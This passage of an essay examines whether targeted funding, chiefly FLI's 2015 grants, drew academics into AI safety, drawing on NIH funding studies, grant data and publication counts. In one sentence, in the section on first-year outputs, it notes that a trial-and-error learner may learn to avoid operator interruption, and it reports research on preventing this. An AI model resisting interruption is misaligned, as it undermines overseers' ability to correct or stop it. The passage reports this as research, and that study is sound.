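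The same reasoning applies to the years after 2015, which is a problem for enthusiasts. Once there were grants for people who thought AI safety important, researchers could profit by calling it important. Anyone who treats their earlier silence as uninformative because interest went unrewarded must treat their later endorsement as uninformative too, because it was rewarded. In the tree example, suppose Oliver learns that Beatrice's employer pays her to say 0.4, so he ignores her figure and moves towards Adam's 0.8. He then learns that Adam earns a commission on every oak he identifies. It would be absurd for Oliver to discount Beatrice's figure and keep Adam's, so he knows no more than when he started.

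The same applies to selection. People who already worry about AI are more likely to enter a field that exists to reduce the danger, so a survey of AI safety researchers will find many worried people, just as a survey of philosophers of religion finds many believers. The most informative opinions come from academics who spoke against their own interest, either by taking the risk seriously before anyone would pay them to work on it or by dismissing it afterwards, when they could easily have had a grant.

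Lewis suggests testing a neglected argument by publishing it and seeing whether experts change their minds. Bostrom's book could have been such a test. If leading computer scientists had read it in 2014 and gradually changed their minds over the next few years, with no money on offer, that would have been strong evidence that they had merely overlooked the question and that the arguments were sound. Musk's gift confounded this test because it came only about six months after the book. Anyone who changed their mind after January 2015 might have been responding to the arguments, the grants, or the example of eminent colleagues.

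Even sincere uptake can mean less agreement than it seems to. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years spent arguing about AI risk, describes a phase when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors called it a waste of time. Within a few years the field had accepted alignment as a central technical problem. According to the memoir, the default attitude became that alignment was of course a problem, but not an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). A researcher with that attitude is included in every count of people working on AI safety, but disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the main reason they gave for doing it.

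## How scientists in other fields respond to targeted money

Nobody has run an experiment on whether grants draw academics into AI safety, but economists have studied the same question in medicine, where funders offer some money for topics they choose and the rest for whatever scientists propose. These studies give a rough idea of how many researchers a grant programme moves into a topic, how long they stay and what it costs.

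### The price of changing topic

The most detailed estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own projects in open competitions. The NIH also publishes requests for applications, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children.

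These requests had much the same purpose as the 2015 call for AI safety proposals. NIH staff told Myers that they wrote them to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the NIH had no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used them to open up relatively neglected fields and support risky work that might do badly in ordinary peer review.

Myers first had to measure how far each request was from each scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine that scores two documents, a and b, by the topics they share:

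Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 ÷ f(j)).

The sum runs over all topics j. The term λ rises with the number of times a topic comes up in document x, and f is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Two papers that both often mention a rare monkey virus therefore score higher than two that both often mention cells.

Myers then looked at who applied. His data contain about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one request, and the scientist applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000. In his model, each scientist weighs the benefits of applying against the drawbacks. A request is more attractive if it offers more money, is closer to what she already does, and is likely, in her view, to draw fewer rivals. He couldn't observe how many rivals she expected, so he predicted the number from how well the request matched other scientists' work.

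This makes it possible to put a price on distance. If V is the value of applying, p the money on offer and s the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, the rate at which scientists trade similarity for money is

(∂V/∂p) ÷ (∂V/∂s).

In words, it is the loss of similarity that one more dollar will just compensate for.

A request's similarity to a scientist's work affected whether she applied far more than the money did. In one version of the model, one standard deviation more similarity raised her chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. Moderate similarity was not enough for most scientists to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

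Myers's main result is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is not very far, and an outsider would probably say that all the projects in Myers's example are virology. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, he picks three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart: a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

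*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that it takes about $4 million to get a scientist to change direction by 30%, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Myers also found that changes of this size are common. Many of the scientists who make them must therefore be unusually willing to move, or have some reason besides the grant.

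Computer scientists might switch topics for much less money. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost over $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can usually start on a new topic with the computers she already has. She still has to learn a new literature and risk being mediocre at the new work. Even so, the average FLI award of about $190,000 was so far below Myers's estimate of what it takes to get a scientist to switch that one would expect it to attract mainly people whose work was already close to the topics in the grant call.

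Myers's price also reflects how much scientists like the topic. If the NIH picks topics that scientists find dull, some of the money compensates them for boredom and not for the difficulty of switching. If it picks topics they already like, they will apply for less money, and the model will overstate how strongly money influences them. Myers discusses both possibilities. Filling gaps in the NIH's portfolio probably means choosing unpopular topics, but Congress also requests research on particular diseases, and it tends to favour those with good scientific opportunities. His method isolates the money needed to offset a topic's distance from scientists' current work only if they, on average, neither like nor dislike the requested topics for their own sake. Suppressed interest would violate this condition, so he would have had to measure it separately.

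### Whether they stay

Myers measured the effect of the money on recipients by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic. Both differences faded after four to five years.

European researchers have looked for the same pattern using different comparisons. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British recipients of physics, engineering and bioscience grants, some for themes chosen by the funder and others for projects the researchers had proposed. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared winners of funding calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research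 with rejected applicants and with similar scientists who had never applied. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites both, along with Myers, as evidence that targeted funding can temporarily shift researchers away from familiar areas. It adds that these shifts may make research less influential, since teams do better on subjects they know.

*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, gives a more pessimistic picture of lasting effects. It compared scientists' publications before, during and after targeted grants with those of scientists who had won ordinary ones. It counted all of a scientist's papers, not only those directly linked to the grant, so that a few papers for the funder would not look like a change of direction when most of the scientist's work was still on the old subject.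 According to the Science|Business news report *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, the study concluded that targeted calls do not change what scientists study in the longer term.

The ordinary grants are essential to this design because scientists' interests drift anyway. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a conference abstract, compares over 10,000 targeted grants with over 80,000 others and also subtracts the change expected without targeted money. Crediting the 2015 grants with the growth of AI safety requires a similar adjustment, because machine learning was changing so quickly that many researchers would have been working on something new by 2018 whoever had funded them.

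If AI safety had followed the same pattern as the NIH's topics, most of the first grantees would have returned to their old subjects by about 2021. Where growth lasted longer, something besides the original grants must have sustained it, such as further grants, new jobs, or progress in AI.

The Swedish comparison with rejected applicants is useful because those applicants wanted the money but did not get it. If they also move towards the topic, the grant cannot be the reason they moved. They may have been heading there already, or preparing the application may have interested them in it. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the effect of funding from the effect of who chose to apply. FLI turned down roughly 250 teams in 2015, and what those teams did next would be better evidence of their interest than the fact that they applied.

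The terms of a grant may matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on people without tenure. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than what scientists did with real ones, but they suggest that an extra two years of funding will not reassure a young researcher who avoids a risky new field because she needs a permanent job.

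### Changing the description instead of the research

A scientist who finds it hard to change her research can describe it differently instead. A proposal takes only a few weeks to write, and the funder often knows little about what she would have done without the grant.

The best evidence compares what scientists promise with what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) examines European Union and NIH programmes that tried to move health research towards work that directly concerns patients. The descriptions of funded projects changed clearly in the direction the funders wanted, but the resulting publications changed less. Applicants may have partly relabelled their work, or they may have meant what they wrote and then found patient-oriented research harder than laboratory work. The paper attributes the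 gap to structural constraints on how health knowledge is produced. In either case, a funder who read only the proposals would have overestimated the change.

Myers found that winners' publications also changed topic, at least for a few years, so relabelling cannot fully explain the response to targeted money. But relabelling is a good reason to distrust counts of AI safety projects based on grant titles and abstracts.

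Nanotechnology shows how relabelling can change the meaning of a field's name. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word for machines that would build things atom by atom. In 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and much of the money that followed went to chemists and materials scientists who studied very small structures and had little interest in Drexler's machines. A count of papers on "nanotechnology" would have overstated the growth of Drexler's subject, because most of the growth was in research he had not called for. The term "AI safety" can also be stretched to cover different kinds of research.

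### When the money is missing

In American stem cell research, by contrast, scientists wanted to do the work but the funding rules got in their way. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that already existed. ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, calls this a ban on federal funding. That is misleading because the policy also allowed the field's first federal funding, as Furman, Murray and Stern point out in *Growing Stem Cells*.

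Furman and colleagues estimated the effect by difference-in-differences, comparing the change in American output after the policy with the change where the policy did not apply, so that worldwide trends cancel out. American research on human embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected without the policy. It recovered after 2003, mainly because of scientists at elite universities and those who collaborated with colleagues abroad.

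In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute, said "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field". Work outside the federal rules required private donors and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment, and it took resources away from his other projects.

Gage had not decided that stem cells were unimportant. His case shows that incentives can hold scientists back, and that rules and inconvenience can do so as well as lack of money. But we know he was interested because he was already doing the research and said he wanted to do more. Furman and colleagues could also see what scientists did in countries with different rules. Before 2015 there was little evidence of either kind for AI safety, because few computer scientists had started such work and then given it up for lack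 of funds, and no country had funded it generously.

The recovery after 2003 also strengthens the case that academics did not have a strong but suppressed interest in AI safety. Scientists at the best universities found ways around the restrictions, and eminent computer science professors faced no such restrictions before 2015.

### Founding a field

Although established scientists are expensive to move, philanthropists often manage to create new fields, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a report for Open Philanthropy. He studied bioethics most thoroughly and looked more briefly at cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, geriatrics, neoliberalism, environmentalism, animal advocacy and the conservative legal movement. In a summary, he concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods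 and that these often work. For an academic field, the methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. Funders of AI safety used several of them within two years: the Puerto Rico conference, FLI's request for proposals and the Berkeley research centre.

Most of these methods do not depend on established researchers changing topic. A fellowship or a new course reaches people who have not yet specialised, and a professorship gives them a reason to stay. Myers measured the cost of getting scientists to move away from topics they had already published on. Doctoral students have published little, so a field can grow quickly through them even if almost no established professors change topic. If AI safety grew this way after 2015, its growth is weak evidence of why professors had ignored it in 2010, because the newcomers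 were different people.

Advocates of cryonics and of Drexler's nanotechnology wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. The publicity irritated scientists in the nearest established fields, and some of them then attacked the advocates. Muehlhauser treats this as one way a young field can fail. Money cannot easily repair the bad reputation that results, because researchers who accept the funding risk their standing with colleagues. AI safety before 2015 had some of the same weaknesses, and the organisers in Puerto Rico seem to have understood this when they excluded journalists and filled their scientific committee with eminent researchers.

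His cases are much weaker evidence than Myers's about the effect of money itself. He had no comparison group of similar fields that philanthropists ignored, several of his examples are political movements, and funders are most likely to back fields that already show signs of growing. His cases do show that an academic field can grow out of a small group with a patient donor.

### What an application reveals

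Together, these studies leave little doubt that researchers respond to targeted money. The response is usually modest and temporary, it is strongest among people already close to the topic, and some of it is probably relabelling of existing work. None of the studies measured what the researchers thought of the topic beforehand, and those opinions cannot be inferred from their behaviour.

Suppose three computer scientists are considering a new grant for AI safety. Ada thinks the subject is important, but her own work is far from it. Ben has no opinion and would need to change direction a little. Carla thinks the subject is overrated, but her current project already almost fits the call for proposals. Using invented numbers, say the grant is worth 3 units to each of them, and each applies if the total is above zero.

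| | Interest in the topic | Cost of moving | Total without the grant | Total with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +2 | −4 | −2 | +1 |
| Ben | 0 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

A funder can't tell why scientists applied for a grant by counting applications. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla all ignore a subject before the grant appears, apply when it does, and leave if it ends. Ada was already interested but incentives held her back, Ben became interested because of the money, and Carla was never interested.

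Targeted money can make a field grow even when many scientists in the profession think it is overfunded. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the NIH greatly increased its spending on defence against biological weapons, and research on anthrax, plague and similar diseases grew severalfold. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the NIH's director, complaining that these priorities were drawing money away from research that mattered more to public health.

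Sociologists have their own version of the incentives explanation. David Hess, Scott Frickel and others use the term "undone science" for research that scientists and funders neglect but that outsiders, often campaigners, consider valuable. In a typical case, residents near a refinery want to know what they are breathing, and neither the company nor any public agency will pay to find out. The sociologists emphasise power, arguing that whoever controls the money decides which questions get answered. Before 2015, MIRI and its donors were in some ways like the residents, since they wanted research that universities were not doing. However, the term reflects the view of people who want the research done. Cryonics enthusiasts could also call their subject undone science, and most biologists would reply that they had deliberately chosen not to study it.

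The example suggests that applications would be more informative if we also measured how far applicants moved from their earlier research. Ada had to move four times as far as Carla for the same grant, and Myers's method can measure such distances by comparing what researchers published before and after. If many of the people who took up AI safety in 2015 had worked on distant topics and received small grants, interest is a likely reason. If nearly all of them already worked on closely related topics, they might have applied even if they thought little of the subject. The comparison has to use their later papers rather than their proposals, because Carla can easily make her project sound as ambitious as Ada's.

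## Who applied when money was offered

FLI's 2015 competition is the best source on how far applicants had to move from their earlier work, because FLI published the rules, the winners' names, the amount it recommended for each and a list of their early papers. Other funders have since run similar competitions with more money, when AI was far more capable.

### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute opened the competition on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's gift, and gave applicants until 1 March. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a curriculum vitae to enter. Project grants would range from roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and last up to three years. A new centre for AI policy could receive up to $1.5 million.

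Almost any work on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" qualified, including studies of privacy, autonomous weapons and unemployment. FLI excluded work that aimed only to make AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but a near-term problem also counted if solving it was likely to be a first step. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education and on law, ethics and economics.

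FLI's rules suggest that its staff believed something like the incentives explanation. Applicants did not need to have published on the subject, because FLI hoped to attract people to areas where they "may not have had opportunities before". It also wanted to pay for research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. FLI wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a bad one for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA. FLI's grants were unusual. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, but FLI's came fairly close.

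A panel screened the summaries and invited the best applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a second panel ranked them. Most of the criteria were standard for science funding, such as originality, feasibility and the team's qualifications, with extra weight on value for money. Applicants also had to explain how the project fitted into their present research, so the reviewers knew a lot about how far each applicant was proposing to move from it. FLI has not published the rejected proposals.

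The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 16 reviewers and $105 million in requests, or about $350,000 per applicant. Of nearly 300 applicants, 37 won funding, or about 12 percent, and the winners received about 7 percent of the total requested by all applicants.

The response was strong for a new funder that gave five weeks' notice, but it came from a small part of the profession. NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, drew nearly 4,000 people that year, and some of FLI's applicants were not computer scientists. Most AI researchers did not apply, though an initial application needed only about 500 words. They may have thought the subject unimportant, never heard of the competition, or already had enough money.

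### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, an adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that FLI's $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. In about May, they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After the final panel meeting in June, they settled on enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

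According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's grant was also meant to solve a timing problem. Musk's money came in three annual installments of $2 million. If FLI had committed the full $2 million in the first year and a quarter of it had gone to one-year projects, it would have had $500,000 in each of the next two years that it could not spend on the projects it had chosen. The grant removed this problem, and Open Philanthropy's staff also helped about ten teams spread their budgets over three years.

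In the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff were pleased with the proposals overall, but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's summary of the reviewers' opinions had led them to expect. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Amodei had also argued for sending 11 doubtful proposals to the second round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. Between eight and twelve of the awards therefore probably depended on Open Philanthropy's money or Amodei's support. With a slightly smaller budget or a different adviser, the same 300 applications would have produced perhaps 27 grants, so the number of awards is a poor measure of interest.

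GiveWell reports that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out after FLI advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. FLI gave this advice because reviewers in the first round had favoured cheap projects. GiveWell suspected that the long second application, the modest sums and the pressure on budgets had contributed to the withdrawals. It also suspected that this was partly why few of the winners worked on deep learning, by then the most active area of AI. Nobody asked the people who withdrew for their reasons, but deep learning researchers had the best alternatives in 2015, including very well-paid jobs in industry, so they could be expected to leave first when the offer got worse.

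### What $190,000 can buy

The average award was about $190,000, inflated by a $1.5 million grant to Bostrom for the policy centre that Oxford and Cambridge were to run together. Half of the awards were for $125,000 or less, and twelve were below the $100,000 that FLI had advertised as the bottom of its range. The smallest was $20,000. AI Impacts, a project at MIRI that studies how AI is likely to develop, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this and another $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

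Myers put the price of a 30 percent change of direction at about $4 million, about 21 times the average FLI award of $190,000. If the price were proportional to the size of the change, the average award would move a scientist by 1.4 percent. Even if computer scientists cost a tenth as much to move as biologists, it would move one of them by only 14 percent. Applicants also had only one chance in eight of winning, so the average award was worth about $23,000 to someone deciding whether to apply.

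Open Philanthropy's staff were surprised too, because many of the three-year projects cost around $60,000 a year, less than the staff would have expected to pay for one graduate student.

The many people who applied for so little money may already have been interested in the subject, or worked so close to it that they hardly had to change direction. Few of them may have intended to change direction themselves. FLI allowed grantees to spend the money on students and postdoctoral researchers, so a professor could keep her own research programme and put one student on the new topic. Myers's price does not apply here, because the student has no established direction to give up.

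### How far the winners had to move

Judging by their earlier careers, the project leaders who received the 37 awards fall roughly into three groups: people who were already worried about advanced AI, people who had worked on the same problem for other reasons, and people who brought familiar methods to a problem that was new to them. The sums come from the list of awards in FLI's annual report.

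| Earlier work of the project leader | Awards | Total | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already concerned with advanced AI, mostly at MIRI, FHI and related groups | 10 | $2.5 million | $106,000 |
| Already working on the same problem for other reasons | 14 | $2.5 million | $198,000 |
| Familiar methods, new problem | 13 | $1.7 million | $101,000 |

Some of these placements are debatable, but moving two or three people between rows would not change the overall result much. About two thirds of the awards and three quarters of the money went to people who had already worked on the problem. MIRI submitted two proposals and won grants for both.

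André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon is typical of the middle row. He had spent years proving mathematically that the software controlling cars, trains and aircraft is correct, and FLI gave him $200,000 to do this faster for systems that use AI. Benjamin Rubinstein in Melbourne had studied how attackers fool learning systems since his doctorate, and received $98,532 to build tools for testing their security. Peter Asaro had written about who is liable when a robot causes harm, and received $116,974 to continue that work. All three subjects fit a broad definition of AI safety, and none of these researchers needed an interest in superintelligence to apply.

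The people in the last row are better evidence of interest. Vincent Conitzer of Duke, an expert on game theory and voting, proposed to work with philosophers and psychologists on machines that make moral judgments. Adrian Weller at Cambridge had worked on the mathematics of probabilistic models and wanted to study AI agents that police other AI agents. Bart Selman at Cornell proposed to use the theory of computational complexity to predict how quickly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Weller received $50,000 and Selman $24,950. The median award for the people who moved furthest was about half that for the people who carried on with a familiar problem, although they should have needed the most if the money had been compensation for the trouble of changing topic. This comparison is limited because most of them kept their old methods, and so did not move very far, and because FLI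 decided the final sums. Still, $24,950 is too little to explain why a senior computer scientist would take up superintelligence.

Daniel Weld of the University of Washington fits the suppressed-interest explanation especially well. He plainly did not need a grant to become interested, since he had written a paper with Etzioni on the safety of autonomous agents in 1994. He then worked mostly on other subjects for two decades. In 2015 he won $200,000 to build planning systems that can recognise the harmful side effects of their actions, which is almost the same problem. However, in the technical abstract of his project, published in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, Weld begins with recent successes in robotics, self-driving cars and Atari games, and argues that safety becomes critical as people put such systems to use. He returned to the problem when the money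 arrived but also, by his own account, when AI had begun to work, so his case fits the ripeness explanation equally well.

Open Philanthropy also judged that nine promising projects would probably not have happened without the competition. It thought that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway, and that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would also have gone ahead. Its staff had low confidence in these judgments because they had not examined the projects in depth. The count of nine is close to the thirteen in the last row of the table, but Open Philanthropy did not name its nine, so they may be different projects.

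### What the first year produced

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the grantees with 43 published, peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that they organised or attended. Open Philanthropy repeated both numbers in its review. But the list of papers includes technical reports from FHI and working papers from MIRI, which had not gone through peer review, and a report on self-improving programs from 2013, two years before the grants.

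Many of the other papers must have been well under way before the money came. The grant period began on 1 September 2015, and four of the technical papers on the list appeared at the February 2016 AAAI conference, which stopped accepting submissions in mid-September. Two of those four came from the group of Stefano Ermon at Stanford, who had a $250,000 grant for reliable probabilistic reasoning. They are about drawing random samples and counting the solutions to logical formulas, which Ermon had begun working on as a student. FLI rightly says of a related paper from the group that the approach lends itself to formal guarantees and verification, but a reader who did not know who had paid for the paper would be unlikely to call it AI safety research.

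Even Russell's grant paid for some ordinary AI research. In one of the listed papers, he and Aijun Bai show how a program can look further ahead by treating similar situations as one. FLI describes the work as giving artificial agents more foresight. That makes AI more capable, and research to make AI more capable was the only kind the rules excluded.

Other papers were new in substance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, described a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot therefore does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being interrupted by its operators, because interruptions reduce its reward. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind showed how to train such a system so that interruptions do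 not affect what it learns. Grantees also started courses, including one at Berkeley on human-compatible AI and one at Harvard on the evolution of morality, "from Primordial Soup to Superintelligent Machines".

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried about relabelling. Its staff named no projects as examples in the review because they wanted to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

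### Who stayed

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the one-year grants ended on 31 August 2016 and the longer ones on 31 August 2018. If the effect had faded after four to five years, as it did at the NIH, few grantees would still have been working on new subjects after about 2021.

Some grantees stayed in their existing research areas. Platzer continued to verify control software, and Michael Wellman at Michigan, who received $200,000 to study the danger that trading programs pose to financial markets, continued to study trading programs. We can't infer from this what effect the grants had or what the two researchers thought about the risks of advanced AI.

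The people who took up new problems are more informative. Conitzer published a book on moral AI in 2024 with two colleagues from the 2015 project, and now runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon that studies cooperation among AI systems. Weller later led work on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Both stayed much longer than four or five years. But Manuela Veloso, who received $200,000 to work on robots that explain their decisions, left Carnegie Mellon in 2018 to run AI research at JPMorgan.

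Ermon is harder to classify. He became famous for his work on diffusion models, a technique for generating images. But he also won a grant in FLI's second competition, in 2018, to work on inferring the values of several agents from their behaviour. That is much closer to alignment than anything his group had published with the first grant. If he was relabelling his work in 2015, doing so seems to have influenced his later research somewhat.

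The students may have mattered more than the professors. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student in 2015 and now leads an alignment group at MIT. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford when he received $88,050 from FLI for a summer school for gifted teenagers. In 2016 he organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field grow. He became a professor at Berkeley, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for his students to work on robustness and value learning, as Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records. Steinhardt was interested in the subject before FLI existed, so the 2015 grant did not draw him to it, but money and jobs in the subject allowed him to make a career of it.

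This sample is small and favours people who became well known. Nearly everyone in it who stayed also found new money or a new job in the subject, so their persistence does not show that they would have stayed without support.

### Later competitions

Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, said its second competition would focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with abilities as broad as a human's, and on strategy for dealing with it, whereas the first had promoted a diverse set of topics (Future of Life Institute, 2018). About ten researchers shared roughly $2 million. Working on reliable software was no longer enough to win a grant, but academics at Stanford, MIT and the University of Texas still applied.

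Most of Open Philanthropy's large university grants can't be used to measure demand, because its staff generally approached or already knew the recipients. Its fellowship for doctoral students, however, was an open competition. In 2018 more than 180 people applied, and Open Philanthropy chose seven, at a total cost of about $1,245,000 over five years. It selected them partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. The success rate of below 4 percent suggests considerable interest among students, though a fellowship also pays for other work a student wants to do.

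Conventional funders also began to support this work. After the open letter of January 2015, an NSF programme director contacted Russell, who persuaded the agency to put language similar to FLI's into a call for research on systems that monitor themselves. In 2023 the NSF started its own programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. In 2015 FLI had told applicants that the kind of project it wanted to fund would generally not suit the NSF. Eight years later, academics could do some of that work with NSF money, and an NSF grant helps far more in a tenure review than one from a small charity.

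In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics, and asked for only 300 words at first. It described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for safety funding (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Applications closed on 15 April. The share of applicants who had never worked on safety before would be a better measure of latent interest than the total, which would mix newcomers with people who already depended on such grants.

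The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Some of the total is for later rounds, so dividing £27 million by 60 would overstate the average award.

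| Competition | Money | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | $6 million advertised, about $7 million awarded | nearly 300 | 37 | 12% |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2018 | about $1.2 million awarded | more than 180 | 7 | under 4% |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million at launch | more than 800 | 60 | under 8% |

Ten years after FLI's grants, established academics still mostly enter AI safety by bringing the tools they already have. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who won funding from the Alignment Project, are eminent economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and they will apply that theory to the control of AI. David Parkes of Harvard won $200,000 from FLI in 2015 to do something similar. Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist also funded by the Alignment Project, will test a method of training neural networks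 that she helped to develop.

### More money or better AI?

Applications nearly tripled between 2015 and 2025, but the number per dollar offered hardly changed after adjusting for inflation. FLI advertised $6 million in 2015 and received about 50 applications per million dollars. The Alignment Project offered £15 million, or about $20 million, and received 40 per million, which is a little over 50 in 2015 dollars. Over that decade, AI went from playing Atari games to writing much of the world's software. If that progress had caused the increase in applications, as the ripeness explanation suggests, each dollar should have attracted more applicants than before.

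Applications for AI safety funding fell relative to the size of the field. Researchers submitted about 1,800 papers to the main machine-learning conference in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025. If interest in AI safety had grown as fast as the field, the Alignment Project would have received several thousand applications.

The 2025 competition covered only alignment, whereas FLI also accepted proposals on unemployment and weapons. By 2025 people who wanted to work on AI safety could also join a company or apply to several other funders, and many had done so. Comparing the two competitions therefore doesn't show that interest fell.

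Applications might also follow the money so closely simply because people apply as long as the likely reward is worth the effort of writing a proposal. When more people apply for the same sum, everyone's chances fall, until the next person decides not to apply. A larger fund attracts more applicants until the chances are poor again. The number of applications would then depend mostly on the size of the fund and the work of applying, whatever the applicants thought of the subject. If so, neither FLI's 300 applications nor the Alignment Project's 800 can measure how many academics had been waiting for a chance to work on AI safety.

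## Publication counts before and after 2015

Publications are better evidence than grant applications of what academics chose to work on, because writing a paper takes far more work than a 500-word application and researchers publish whether or not they have won a grant. About ten groups have counted papers on AI safety or parts of it, and nearly all found rapid growth. However, their totals for a single year differ by a factor of nearly 200, and most of the more careful counts start too late to show what happened in 2015.

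### What counts as an AI safety paper

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant rise in research since 2015. Their search covered ethics, policy, fairness, privacy and explainability as well as alignment. They refined their search terms until about 90 percent of a sample of the results was relevant, but they did not read all the papers. Explainability contributed most to the growth. The journal with the most technical papers in their set was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, as a keyword. Few of the researchers who wrote these papers would have thought they worked in the same field as Bostrom. Juric and colleagues warn that the number of journals and conferences grew, which would raise the count even if researchers'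 interests had stayed the same.

The largest counts come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which trained a machine-learning model to pick out relevant articles from a research database. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315 percent over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312 percent. Both figures work out to growth of about a third per year. In both counts, AI safety made up about 2 percent of all AI research. ETO calls its definition "very broad" and admits that the model sometimes picks out articles on other subjects. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias were among the prominent topics in the first count.

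*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers the 608 most cited publications in the Scopus database with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Of these, 81.58 percent appeared between 2021 and June 2025. The search misses work that used other names for the subject, such as MIRI's writing on "friendly AI", and includes papers that added a fashionable phrase to the abstract. Old papers have had longer to collect citations, so selecting the most cited probably excludes more new papers than old ones and understates the growth. The numbers for the early years are also so small that one person could change them. Roman Yampolskiy wrote 25 of the 608 papers, as many as the University of Oxford produced.

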